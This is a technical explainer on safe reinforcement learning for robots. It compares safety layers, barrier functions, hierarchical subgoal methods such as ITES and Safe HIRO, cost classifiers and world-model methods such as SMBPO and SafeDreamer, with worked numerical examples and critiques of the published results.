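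The method was designed for tasks like Safety Gym's Push, in which a robot has to push a box to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The high-level policy learns by trial and error where the robot should stand to push the box, because this is hard to write down as a planning problem. Avoiding obstacles in known positions is a standard planning problem, so the optimiser handles it without learning from collisions.

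A Lagrangian agent has to balance reward against cost within one policy. Here the high-level policy only chooses subgoals, and the optimiser turns each one into a path that respects the constraints. A poor subgoal early in training should waste time more often than it causes a violation. For example, if the subgoal lies inside an obstacle, the optimiser can plan a path that stops short of the obstacle.

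This protection covers the planned path, which the robot may not follow exactly. A car that takes a bend too wide can hit an obstacle that the path avoids, and Xiong and colleagues' monitor addresses this problem. Pushing a box makes it harder to stay on the path, because the box can slip and move the robot off it.

### Knowledge, computation and the lack of a safe action

The methods differ in how much the designer has to supply and how much the robot has to compute while it moves.

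| Method | Needed in advance | Computation while moving |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | Continuous safety signal; data from varied actions | A small network and a few multiplications per step |
| Lyapunov monitor | Map of hazards; practice on open ground | One pass through a network and one table lookup per possible target |
| HMARL-CBF | Equations of motion; a barrier function for each kind of hazard | A quadratic program per step, with one constraint per neighbour |
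| Trajectory optimisation | Obstacle positions and constraints that the optimiser can handle | Optimisation of a whole path, then path following |

The safety layer takes the least computation, but when the robot has inertia, it also looks ahead the least. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a quadratic program is still fast enough for real-time control, but it grows with the number of neighbours. Optimising a whole path involves many more variables than correcting one action, although the robot can follow the result for several steps before planning again.

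All of these methods choose among safe options, and sometimes there aren't any. The safety layer's exact formula assumes that a safe action exists and doesn't account for the motors' limits. In the earlier example, suppose the robot is at 1.6 metres, well inside the strip, and again proposes (1, 0). The formula gives λ\* = 4.4 and an action of (−1.2, 0). If the robot's top speed is 1, it can get back only to 1.1 metres, which is still inside the strip.

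Barrier function constraints that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. A car might have to brake by at least 4 metres per second squared to avoid the vehicle in front, and by at most 2 to avoid being hit from behind. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the theorem no longer applies. Adding slack to the barrier constraints would always produce an action, but the action could be unsafe.

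The Lyapunov monitor has the same problem when every circle touches a hazard, and Xiong and colleagues give no rule for that case. The shield in *HiSaRL* partly solves the problem by sending the robot back to its last waypoint. This works better for a slow cleaning robot than for a car at speed, which doesn't have enough room to turn around. Dalal and colleagues assume that a real plant has a separate, conservative controller that takes over near the limit and runs until the system is well within the limit again.

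## How can an agent learn to avoid a cost that has no gradient?

Safety layers and barrier functions work with quantities that change gradually, such as the distance to a wall. The ant in the maze has only a 0/1 cost, which records a violation but doesn't show which way leads out.

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, the set of slopes that show how much an output would change if each input changed slightly. Take a robot on a line with a hazard beyond *x* = 1, so that its cost is

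$$c(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The slope of this cost is zero on both sides of the boundary and undefined at the boundary. A robot at 0.99 is a centimetre from a violation, but it gets the same cost and slope as a robot at 0.2.

Gorbov and colleagues call the costs in their tasks "inherently non-differentiable" and give this as a reason for leaving Safe HIRO out of their main experiments. Gradient-based learning is still possible with a 0/1 cost, and every agent they trained in those experiments used it. Reinforcement learning rarely has the derivative of the reward either, because the environment returns a number rather than a formula. The missing derivative is a problem only for methods that need to know how the cost would change if the agent chose a slightly different action or subgoal.

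### Where the slope has to come from

ITES trains both of its policies with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. The high-level policy outputs a subgoal *s_g*, the loss *L* scores it, and the chain rule shows how to change the policy's weights θ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_g}\cdot\frac{\partial s_g}{\partial\theta}$$

The policy network supplies the second factor, but the first exists only if the loss changes gradually as the subgoal moves. If the designer put the raw cost *c*(*s_g*) into the loss, the cost's slope would be zero, so it would never influence the policy. The same is true of an action at the low level.

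An agent with only a few options doesn't need a gradient, because it can compare them all. HiLiTE's high-level policy chooses among a handful of subgoals this way. Dalal and colleagues note that with discrete actions, a designer can train a classifier on logged data and remove the actions it predicts will cause a violation. With continuous actions there are infinitely many options, so the agent has to get a gradient from another source or search a sample of the actions.

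### Sampling costs from a random policy

Policy-gradient methods let the agent act at random around its preferred action and then make the low-cost actions more likely. The gradient of expected cost is

$$\nabla_\theta J_C=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t C_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\,|\,s_t)\Big]$$

where *C_t* is the total cost from step *t* onwards. The formula differentiates only the probability of the action, which the policy network computes. The cost enters as a plain number, so it can jump from 0 to 1 without causing any trouble.

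The randomness smooths out the step. Suppose the robot aims for a point and lands around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. It lands in the hazard 15.9% of the time if it aims for 0.9, and 18.4% of the time if it aims for 0.91. The expected cost therefore has a slope of about 2.4 at 0.9, even though each landing has a cost of either 0 or 1.

Estimating the slope accurately takes many landings. With 100 landings around 0.9, the estimate will typically be wrong by about a quarter. If the robot aims for 0.5, only about one landing in 3.5 million is a violation, so the samples contain no sign of the hazard until the robot goes closer to it.

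*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) tested four constrained policy-gradient methods on 16 simulated tasks. One of them, CarRun, rewards a car for driving fast between two boundary lines and adds cost when it crosses a line or exceeds a speed limit. Three of the methods brought the cost to between 87% and 102% of the cost limit, and the fourth ended at nearly four times the limit. An agent trained without the constraint incurred 19 times the limit. Jumps in the cost didn't prevent learning, but training took 200 updates with 32,000 steps of fresh experience each, or 6.4 million steps in total. The longest task, for a four-legged robot, took 96 million.

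The Lagrangian method had more trouble when costs were rare. In the Gather tasks, where robots collect apples and avoid bombs with a cost limit of 0.2 per episode, it exceeded the limit by 9% with a ball-shaped robot and by 35% with a car. The other three methods stayed within the limit for all four robots, but with them the four-legged robot earned at most 14% of the reward achieved without constraints. These are the best results from a search over training settings, averaged over four runs. None of the methods avoided violations throughout training, and Gronauer concludes that they may be unsuitable for a real robot that must satisfy its constraints while it explores.

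Gronauer also found it crucial to reduce the random variation gradually during training. This variation gives the cost a slope, but it also sometimes pushes the robot over the boundary. In the example of the robot on the line, if the robot still aims for 0.9 but its standard deviation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02, the chance of landing in the hazard falls from 16% to almost nothing.

### Learning a critic that has a slope

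A cost critic *Q_c*(*s*, *a*) is trained on the same 0/1 records, but because it is a neural network, it has a slope with respect to the action. The agent can then compute how predicted cost would change if it moved slightly faster or turned slightly more. ITES does this with its high-level critic *Q_c^h*, using the subgoal in place of the action.

The true future cost may still be a step function. A robot that brakes a little late might spend three time steps in the strip, and one that brakes later still might spend four. Between those two braking points, the true slope is zero except at the jump from three to four. A network trained on both outcomes normally smooths out the jump, which gives the policy a direction to follow.

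But training fits the critic's predictions, not its slopes. Suppose the true cost is 10.0 at low speed and 10.4 at high speed. If the critic predicts 10.3 and 10.1, both predictions are off by only 0.3, but the predicted cost falls as speed rises, so the policy learns to speed up. The critic also has to keep learning as the policy changes, because future cost depends on the agent's later actions.

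Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with HRAC-LAG, a version of HRAC they built with a Lagrange multiplier. They report that ITES had 42% fewer violations than HRAC-LAG in the C-shaped maze, at similar success rates, and attribute the difference partly to HRAC-LAG's noisy cost estimates. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because ITES adds a classifier and a world model and keeps a cost critic for choosing subgoals.

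### Training a classifier to stand in for the cost

Whether a place is hazardous doesn't depend on the policy, at least when the hazards don't move, so the ITES cost model *C_M* is easier to learn than a critic. It takes the place to judge and the agent's current state as inputs, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In Safety Gym, the current state includes distance-sensor readings that reveal nearby hazards. The ant in the maze has no such readings.

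Gorbov and colleagues train the model with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier with two classes:

$$L_{\text{BCE}}=-\,y\log C_M-(1-y)\log(1-C_M)$$

The label *y* is 1 for a safe state and 0 for a hazardous one. If the model outputs 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the state is safe and 2.30 when it is hazardous, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Training proceeds as follows:

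1. The ant takes 30,000 random steps, equal to 60 full episodes, and stores what it encounters.
2. The model trains on these data for 100 epochs, or complete passes.
3. The main training begins, and after every episode the model trains again on stored experience, with safe and unsafe states in balanced numbers.

Balancing the data in the last step matters because most states are safe. If 2% of stored states are hazardous, a model that outputs 0.98 everywhere is right 98% of the time and has an average loss of only 0.10, but its slope is zero. On balanced data, the same constant output has a loss of 1.97, which is worse than the 0.69 for always outputting 0.5. The model can get below 0.69 only by learning where the hazards are.

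Once the model has roughly learned the boundary, the high-level policy can use it through the subgoal loss, which includes −*C_M*. The gradient of *C_M* gives the direction to move the subgoal to make it safer. For the low-level policy, ITES applies the same model to a position that the world model predicts, so the gradient has to pass through the world model to reach the action.

Anyone reimplementing ITES should check which label means safe. The paper's text defines the output as the probability that a state is safe, which fits the minus sign in the loss, but a heatmap in the appendix uses 1 for hazardous and 0 for safe. Combining the heatmap's labels with the published loss would train the high-level policy to place subgoals inside the danger strip.

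### Where the classifier's slope fades

For the robot on the line, a simple classifier might learn a logistic curve. To match the cost, the formula below gives the probability of a hazard, so *C_M* would be 1 minus this value:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1)/w}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dx}=\frac{p(x)\,\big(1-p(x)\big)}{w}$$

The width *w* sets how gradually the curve rises. With *w* = 0.1, the values are:

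| Position *x* | Probability of hazard | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.993 | 0.07 |

Near the hazard's boundary, the classifier's gradient pushes the policy strongly back towards safety. The gradient almost vanishes at both 0.5 and 1.5. This does little harm at 0.5, where the robot is well clear of the hazard, but at 1.5 the robot is deep inside it and most needs a gradient to guide it out.

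More training can make this worse. If the boundary is sharp, the classifier lowers its loss by making the curve steeper there. With *w* = 0.02, the predictions at 0.9 and 1.1 are closer to the correct labels, but the slope at both points falls from 1.97 to 0.33. At 1.5 it is less than a billionth. A perfect classifier would reproduce the original step, with no slope on either side, so the method relies on the classifier remaining slightly blurred.

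ITES penalises the probability *p* itself, but a designer could keep the slope inside the hazard by penalising the negative logarithm of the safe probability, −log(1 − *p*). The slope is then *p*/*w*. With a width *w* of 0.1, it is 9.9 at 1.5 and 0.07 at 0.5, so the penalty pushes the robot strongly out of the hazard and has almost no effect when the robot is safely outside.

A large weight on the safety term can also compensate for a weak slope. With the ITES weight of 800, a slope of 0.07 still changes the loss by more than 50 per unit of distance. But Gorbov and colleagues used a weight of 10 in Safety Gym, and they chose these weights empirically. The size of the slope depends on how sharp the classifier is, so a weight that works early in training may be too small later.

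### Rare violations and misleading probabilities

The classifier can only learn about hazards that the ant has entered. After the 30,000 random steps in the C-shaped maze, the classifier identified 20–30% of the hazardous states, so the high-level policy began training with most of the danger strip unmarked. The ant has to collect the missing examples by walking into the strip. Gorbov and colleagues say that about 500,000 steps, or 1,000 full episodes, were enough for competent performance.

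They measure competence with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards the model finds. The test data came from 30,000 steps of random movement. A randomly moving ant tends to stay near its starting point, so a good score on this data is weak evidence of competence at the tip of the wall, where the ant must pass close to the strip.

Rarer violations would make the warm-up less useful. If random movement causes one violation in 10,000 steps, the warm-up yields about three hazardous examples. In a balanced batch of 128 states, those three examples would fill 64 places, so each would appear about 21 times. Gorbov and colleagues say that balancing reduces overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a general pattern. With so few violations, balancing could increase overfitting instead. The model might mark three small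 patches as dangerous and treat the rest of the hazard as safe.

As the agent becomes safer, it produces fewer new violations for the cost model to learn from. ITES stores up to a million states for the cost model, so old examples remain available for a long time. This works in the maze because the strip never moves, so old labels stay correct.

Balancing also affects whether the classifier's output can be read as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if, among the states it rates 90% safe, about 90% are safe. Suppose again that 2% of states are hazardous and that the model can't tell from its inputs which ones. Its best estimate from the original data would be a 2% chance of hazard for each state. Balancing makes hazards 49 times as common relative to safe states, which raises the estimate to 50%.

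The bias disappears where the inputs fully determine the outcome, because an ideal model then outputs 0 or 1 either way. Elsewhere it makes the agent more cautious, which is acceptable if the agent only uses the output to compare subgoals or follow its gradient. The bias would matter if a designer set a rule such as "issue only subgoals that are at least 95% safe". The F1 score doesn't test calibration, because it depends only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls.

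### Searching without a slope

An agent can also try many choices and keep the ones with the lowest cost. The cross-entropy method does this for sequences of actions. (It shares its name with the classifier's loss but is a search procedure.) A typical version for constrained problems works as follows:

1. Draw several hundred action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Use a model to predict the reward and cost of each one.
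3. Among the sequences within the cost limit, keep those with the highest reward. If too few are within the limit, keep those with the lowest cost.
4. Move the distribution's mean and spread to match the sequences kept, and repeat.

After a few rounds, the agent carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again at the next step. According to Gorbov and colleagues, SafeDreamer, a single-level method in their comparison, combines a constrained version of this search with a learned world model. The search only adds up the predicted costs, so each one can be 0 or 1.

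Searching takes much more computation than running a trained policy, which needs only one pass through its network for each movement. Searching over 500 sequences of ten actions for five rounds takes 25,000 predictions per movement. The ant has eight joints, so a ten-step plan contains 80 numbers, and random sampling covers such a large space poorly. The search can also get stuck when the agent is in the middle of a wide hazard. If every sampled plan stays inside for all ten steps, they all have a cost of 10, and comparing them doesn't help the agent find a way out.

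A hierarchy makes the search much smaller. A subgoal in the maze is a pair of coordinates, so a high-level policy could search over two numbers instead of 80. CoSHRL similarly samples waypoints and rejects routes whose predicted cost is too high. But to score a subgoal, the agent still has to estimate the cost of reaching it, and errors in that estimate can lead a search to bad subgoals as easily as they can lead a gradient update to them.

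### Writing a dense cost by hand

Sometimes the designer can replace the 0/1 cost with one that grows as the robot approaches the hazard. Such a cost is called dense because it gives information at nearly every step. For example, it could rise from 0 at half a metre from the strip to 1 at the edge and stay at 1 inside:

$$c_{\text{dense}}=\min\!\Big(1,\;\max\big(0,\;1-\text{distance}/0.5\big)\Big)$$

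The cost now has a gradient before the agent reaches the strip. To define such a cost, the designer must know where the hazard is and be able to measure the agent's distance to it. This is easy in a simulator but may be hard on a real robot whose only signal is a bump sensor.

The new cost also changes the task. Suppose one route cuts straight through the strip, with ten steps inside and four on the way in and out at an average cost of 0.5, for a dense cost of 12. Another route stays a quarter of a metre outside for 50 steps, for a dense cost of 25. An agent minimising dense cost will choose the first route, although its original cost is 10 and the second route's is 0. A cost limit of 25 also no longer means 25 steps in the hazard, so the designer has to choose a new limit.

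Widening the danger zone doesn't give the cost a gradient, because the cost still jumps at the new edge. When Dalal and colleagues tested penalty zones, the best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty led to highly negative returns.

### Does a safety layer need a differentiable cost?

Gorbov and colleagues say that the safety layer in Safe HIRO needs a differentiable cost function for training. The published method for training such a layer doesn't support this. Dalal and colleagues fit the sensitivities σ(*s*) by ordinary regression:

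$$\min_w\sum_{(s,a,s')}\Big(\bar c(s')-\bar c(s)-\sigma_w(s)^{\top}a\Big)^2$$

The data are the values of the safety signal before and after each action. Training differentiates the network σ with respect to its weights *w* but never differentiates the signal. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) uses the same regression in a multi-agent version, on single steps taken at random. Dalal and colleagues describe the safety layer as differentiable, so a policy can learn through the layer's corrections. This does not require the cost to be differentiable.

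The regression would therefore run on a 0/1 cost, but the resulting layer would work badly. The earlier robot, for example, is 0.8 metres east of its starting point, the strip begins at 1 metre, and each step lasts half a second, so the robot enters the strip if its eastward speed exceeds 0.4 metres per second. If the training actions are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the best linear fit predicts a cost of 0.63 times the speed. With the bound at 0.5, halfway between safe and unsafe, the layer allows speeds up to 0.79. At that top speed, the robot would end up 0.2 metres inside the strip.

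A lower bound of 0.25 would stop the robot almost exactly at the edge, but only from this starting point. At 0.9 metres, the right bound would be 0.14. Deep inside the strip, where no single action changes the cost, the fitted sensitivity is zero and the layer's formula divides by zero.

So the layer needs a signal that is roughly linear over one step. Distance to the nearest wall has this property, even though it isn't differentiable everywhere. In a corridor, for example, it has a kink in the middle, where the nearest wall changes.

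### ITES and Safe HIRO on CarRun

Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with Safe HIRO, from Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, on two versions of CarRun. One version has a 0/1 cost, and the other has a dense cost that includes the distance to the walls. The safety metric can be negative, and lower values are better.

| Cost signal | Method | Reward | Safety metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 | ITES | 750.1 | −228.7 |
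| 0/1 | Safe HIRO | – | – |
| Dense | ITES | 750.1 | −228.7 |
| Dense | Safe HIRO | 216 | −480 |

Gorbov and colleagues say Safe HIRO can't train on a 0/1 cost, but they don't report a failed attempt. With the dense cost, Safe HIRO had a better safety score than ITES but 29% of ITES's reward. The researchers credit Safe HIRO's safety score to the distance information, which ITES doesn't use.

The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that Safe HIRO was safer as the original task defines safety. Gorbov and colleagues say that ITES never entered the dangerous zone, so its 0/1 cost was already zero and Safe HIRO couldn't have improved on it. The metric also depends on speed, so a slow car in the middle of the road would get a good safety score and a poor reward. Safe HIRO's results show the same pattern.

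The table doesn't show the spread between training runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference is chance. ITES has the same two figures on both versions. Separate training runs would be unlikely to match to the last digit, so these figures probably come from a single agent.

The task the cars were performing is also unclear. Gorbov and colleagues describe CarRun in one place as driving straight at the highest allowed speed and in another as reaching a series of goals, with a reward of 1,000 for each. They say the safety metric follows the benchmark's original convention. But Gronauer, who created the benchmark, describes costs for crossing boundaries and speeding, with a limit of 25 per episode, and his plots show costs of zero or more. A score of −228.7 has no clear relation to that limit.

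A fairer comparison would give Safe HIRO a continuous signal learned from the 0/1 cost, such as a classifier's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the logistic curve, the log-odds are (*x* − 1)/*w*, which has the same slope at any distance from the boundary. With *w* = 0.1, the robot at 0.8 metres has log-odds of −2, and each unit of speed adds 5. Keeping the log-odds at or below zero limits the speed to 0.4, the same limit that the safety layer produced from direct distance measurements. A real classifier's log-odds would be less regular, particularly in places the robot had rarely visited, but Safe HIRO could then train on the same 0/1 cost as ITES.

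## What does a learned world model add, and where does it mislead?

The ITES cost model rates places, but the ant's low-level policy chooses movements for eight joints. A world model predicts where a movement will take the ant, so the cost model can rate that place before the ant moves. Feeding each predicted state back into the world model produces an imagined rollout several steps long. For the drifting spaceship, such a rollout can show the crash while there is still time to brake, which a one-step safety layer can't do.

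The world model also carries the classifier's slope back to the action. Take the robot on the line again, at 0.8 metres, with a hazard that begins at 1 metre and steps of half a second. At a speed of 0.2, the world model predicts that the robot will reach 0.9. With the logistic curve from before, the hazard probability *p* there is 0.27 and rises by 1.97 per metre, and each extra unit of speed moves the predicted position *x'* by 0.5 metres. By the chain rule,

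$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial p}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial a}=1.97\times 0.5\approx 0.98$$

Slowing down by 0.1 therefore lowers the predicted risk by roughly 0.1. This method doesn't need hand-written equations of motion, which a control barrier function requires. It depends instead on two learned networks, and an error in either can make a dangerous movement look safe.

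### How ITES uses imagined rollouts

To train the low-level policy, ITES repeats the following procedure:

1. Take a state *s* and a subgoal *s_g* from stored experience.
2. Draw a number *n* between 1 and *k* − 1, with every value equally likely.
3. Let the current low-level policy choose an action, predict the next state with the world model, and continue from there until the rollout is *n* steps long.
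4. Score only the last state, *s_n*, with the cost model.

The score then enters the policy's loss:

$$L^l=-Q^l(s,a,s_g)-\beta^l_{\text{safe}}\,C_M\big(\phi(s_n),\,s\big)$$

The critic *Q^l* predicts the internal reward for approaching the subgoal. Rollouts last up to 19 steps in the ant maze and up to 9 in Safety Gym with *k* = 10.

Gorbov and colleagues set the weight β to 6 in the ant maze. A change from certain danger to certain safety is then worth about as much as being half a metre closer to the subgoal throughout a 20-step leg. In Safety Gym the weight is 0.001, so the same change is worth as much as being one millimetre closer for one step. Unless the implementation rescales the rewards, imagination can have had little influence on the robot's movements there, and most of the safety must have come from the choice of subgoals.

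The ITES paper's introduction describes the world model as a way to verify actions before the agent takes them. In the published algorithm, however, the agent takes its actions straight from the policy, and the model's rollouts affect only training. This keeps the trained agent fast, but nothing corrects the policy if it proposes a bad movement in an unfamiliar place.

Imagined rollouts also can't reveal a hazard that the classifier hasn't learned, so the ant still has to walk into the danger strip before the classifier can recognize it. The world model has to learn where walls are from coordinates alone, using examples in which the ant's forward movement stops. Until it has enough of these examples, it may predict that the ant walks through a wall to the safe ground behind it.

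### One random state from the path

Gorbov and colleagues call the score of a random state an unbiased estimate of the rollout's average safety, and conclude that training on it improves safety along the whole trajectory in expectation. The claim about the average is correct, since each of the 19 states is equally likely to be the last one. But the average can look safe even when a violation somewhere in the rollout is almost certain.

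Suppose two of the 19 imagined states each have a 0.9 probability of lying in the danger strip, and the other 17 each have a probability of 0.05. The average risk is

$$\frac{2\times 0.9+17\times 0.05}{19}\approx 0.14$$

If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.1² × 0.95¹⁷, which is above 0.99. The risks at states one step apart are hardly independent, but the probability can't be lower than 0.9, because each of the two dangerous states carries that risk alone.

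The average risk is still sensible for a CMDP, because multiplying it by 19 gives the expected number of steps in the strip, 2.65. It misleads when a designer wants to limit the chance of any violation. A path with one certain violation and 18 safe states has an average risk of 0.053. A path with a risk of 0.06 in every state has an average of 0.06, so training favours the first path. Yet the first path always includes a violation, while the second would avoid one 31% of the time if violations in different states were independent, and more often if they tend to occur together. A designer with a chance constraint could score the riskiest state in each rollout instead.

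Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the scores of all the imagined states, but training became less stable and the agent less safe. They explain that gradients can explode over 10 to 20 imagined steps and that prediction errors accumulate. Gradients can explode because each step multiplies the gradient as it passes backwards through the rollout. If every step multiplies it by 1.2, it is about 32 times larger after 19 steps.

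Drawing *n* at random only partly avoids these problems. It shortens the average rollout from 19 steps to 10, which roughly halves the computation and makes long chains less common. But when *n* is 19, the last state has as much accumulated error as in a fixed 19-step rollout, and its gradient passes through as many steps.

The poor results may have a simpler explanation. If the weight β is unchanged, summing all 19 scores instead of scoring one randomly drawn state makes the safety term's expected gradient 19 times as large. Dividing the sum by 19 would give the same expected gradient as the random draw, with less noise. Gorbov and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the weight, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring one state is better than averaging all of them.

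### What an averaged ensemble hides

The ITES world model is an ensemble of eight small networks trained to make the same prediction. Gorbov and colleagues average the networks' outputs to get the next state. Their settings also list six of the networks as "elites", presumably the most accurate ones, but they don't explain how they use the elites in the average.

Averaging reduces errors that differ between the networks. If each of eight predictions is typically off by 8 centimetres, and the errors are independent, their average is off by about 3. Gorbov and colleagues say that this reduces both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, but the second claim is doubtful. If the ant sometimes slips, averaging leaves the slips out of the prediction but doesn't make them less frequent.

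Averaging the networks' predictions can also hide a danger that every network predicts. For example, suppose a robot is heading for a safe gap 0.6 metres wide between two hazards. Four networks predict that it will drift half a metre left of the gap's centre, and four predict half a metre right. All eight predicted positions lie inside a hazard, but their average lies in the middle of the gap, where the classifier gives a high safety score. Scoring each position separately and then averaging the scores would give a risk close to 1.

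The networks tend to disagree more where they have little data, so a wide spread in their predictions is a sign that the rollout is unreliable. An agent could penalise movements with a wide spread, or end the rollout when the spread passes a threshold. ITES passes only the average prediction to the classifier, so the policy treats predictions the same way whether or not the networks agree.

### Preparing for the worst prediction

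*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) presents SMBPO, a single-level algorithm whose guarantee relies on the worst prediction instead of the average one. It is designed for systems in which any disaster soon follows the mistake that caused it. A car speeding towards a pedestrian, for example, reaches a point where braking can no longer prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call states past that point irrecoverable, and assume that a violation follows within *H*\* steps of any such state, whatever the agent does. For the car, *H*\* is about the time it takes to stop. At 15 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, that is 3 seconds, or 30 steps of a tenth of a second.

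SMBPO treats a violation as a state that the agent never leaves and where it receives a reward of −*C* at every step from then on. The penalty has to be large enough that no reward collected before the crash can make up for it:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

Here *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. The bound comes from comparing a reckless agent that earns *r*_max for *H*\* steps and −*C* forever after with a safe agent that earns only *r*_min forever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a disaster that arrives within 10 steps needs a penalty just above 0.11 per step. If it can take 100 steps, the penalty has to exceed 1.7, and with 500 steps it has to exceed 151. The penalty has to grow quickly with the delay because discounting gives distant disasters less weight.

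If the agent knew the true dynamics, the best policy under this penalty would always choose a safe action when one was available. To extend the result to a learned model, Thomas and colleagues let the model output a set of possible next states. The agent rates each action by the worst state in the set, which gives a pessimistic value *Q*. In any state where some action satisfies

$$Q(s,a)\ge\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

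the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- A designer has specified which states count as violations.
- Actions have predictable results, although an appendix outlines an extension to random ones.
- Violations follow within *H*\* steps of becoming unavoidable.
- The true next state is always in the predicted set.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A model far from its training data would need a very wide set of states to be sure of including the true one. A set that wide will usually contain a terrible state, so no action passes the test and the theorem no longer applies.

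SMBPO's guarantee motivates its design but doesn't cover the agent that was tested, because the practical algorithm departs from the proof. The algorithm picks one network at random from an ensemble for each imagined step, so its rollouts contain different predictions and preserve some of the variety that ITES averages away. But when SMBPO trains its critic, it averages over these outcomes instead of taking the worst. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better and suggest that the worst case was too conservative and hampered exploration. The ensemble's few point predictions will also almost never contain the exact next state of a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

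The SMBPO experiments used four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. Rollouts of 10 steps worked slightly better than rollouts of 5. In plots averaged over five runs, SMBPO earned similar or better returns than four safe methods without world models, with a fraction of the violations during training. A higher fixed penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning.

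Part of SMBPO's advantage comes from the designer's definition of a violation, which it can apply to imagined states to penalise falls that have not yet happened. The other methods had to learn about risk from actual falls. The tasks also suit SMBPO's main assumption, because a robot that has lost its balance hits the ground quickly. In the ant maze, SMBPO would treat a single step in the danger strip as the end of the episode, so it could not use a cost limit of 25.

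### Planning from camera images

SMBPO and ITES predict positions and speeds directly. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, most irrelevant to safety, and predicting all of them step after step would be slow and error-prone. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a latent model, which compresses each image into 48 variables with 48 possible values each and keeps a memory of earlier observations. The model predicts how this compressed state changes, and other networks estimate the reward and cost from it.

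One version of SafeDreamer plans at every step with the constrained cross-entropy search from the previous section. It samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps and refines them over six rounds, which takes 45,000 predicted steps per decision. To decide whether a sequence is safe, it scales up the predicted cost to a whole episode:

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\hat c_i<b$$

Here *H* is the plan's length (15 steps), *L* is the episode's length, *ĉ_i* is the predicted cost at step *i*, and *b* is the threshold. The formula leaves out discounting. Huang and colleagues set *b* to 2 for tasks with images. With 1,000-step episodes, a plan passes only if its predicted costs total less than 0.03, so a single clear violation rules it out.

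A threshold of zero would stop the planner from working, because a trained cost model may output a small positive number even in a safe place. No plan would pass, and the search would choose plans only for their low predicted cost. Even a threshold of 2 leaves little room. If the cost model outputs 0.003 in safe places, the predicted episode cost is 3 and the planner rejects every plan. In tasks with sensor readings instead of images, the team computed the cost from the predicted readings and could set the threshold to zero.

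The test also ignores any cost beyond the plan's 15 steps. A hazard 20 steps ahead adds nothing to the sum, even if the robot is already moving too fast to avoid it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second version that ranks the safe plans by reward minus weighted cost, using a cost critic to estimate costs after step 15.

A better model wouldn't remove this blind spot. As a comparison, Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of search in an exact copy of the simulator, so the predictions contained no errors. The planner still had trouble staying safe in a task with many moving obstacles, which they attribute to its limited horizon and lack of a cost critic. This planner sampled only 150 sequences per round, so the smaller search may also have contributed.

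The third version of SafeDreamer chooses actions directly from a trained policy, without searching when the robot acts. It trains the policy on imagined 15-step rollouts, with a Lagrangian penalty on predicted cost. This version, not the planners, achieved the paper's headline result of a 94.3% reduction in cost at a reward similar to that of LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model. The result covers five image-based tasks after 2 million training steps. In one of them, the best strategy was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in a box and push quickly. The trained policy discovered this strategy, but the planners had difficulty finding it, perhaps because they tried too few plans and looked only 15 steps ahead.

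A rich latent model takes time to train. Gorbov and colleagues trained ITES and SafeDreamer in the ant maze for the same number of steps on the same graphics card. ITES took 24 hours and SafeDreamer took 72.

### Switching between a plan and a policy

Three members of the ITES team had earlier built SPOWL, a single-level method described in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025). SPOWL has both a planner and a policy trained to respect a cost constraint, and it doesn't always follow the planner. It plans only three steps ahead in a latent model and uses reward and cost critics to estimate what follows. The latent model doesn't reconstruct the robot's sensor readings. When the team added a network that did, reward fell and safety didn't improve.

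SPOWL's planner uses a safety threshold that changes with the policy. It simulates several plans that follow the policy and averages their predicted reward and cost. Other plans qualify only if they match or beat both averages. Suppose the policy's plans average a reward of 12 and a cost of 4. A plan with a reward of 13 and a cost of 3 qualifies, but one with a reward of 20 and a cost of 5 doesn't. Once training has brought the policy's average cost down to 1, the plan with a cost of 3 no longer qualifies.

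Latyshev and colleagues introduced this rule after fixed thresholds failed. When they included the critic's long-term estimate in a plan's cost, early estimates were high because the policy was still unsafe. A low threshold then blocked nearly every plan and learning stalled, while a high one allowed far more violations. When they counted only the three imagined steps, the agent detected hazards too late. A limit of one violation per three-step plan would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, and limits strict enough to prevent them greatly reduced reward.

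A relative threshold can also accept dangerous plans early in training, when the policy itself is dangerous and a plan may qualify because it is slightly less so.

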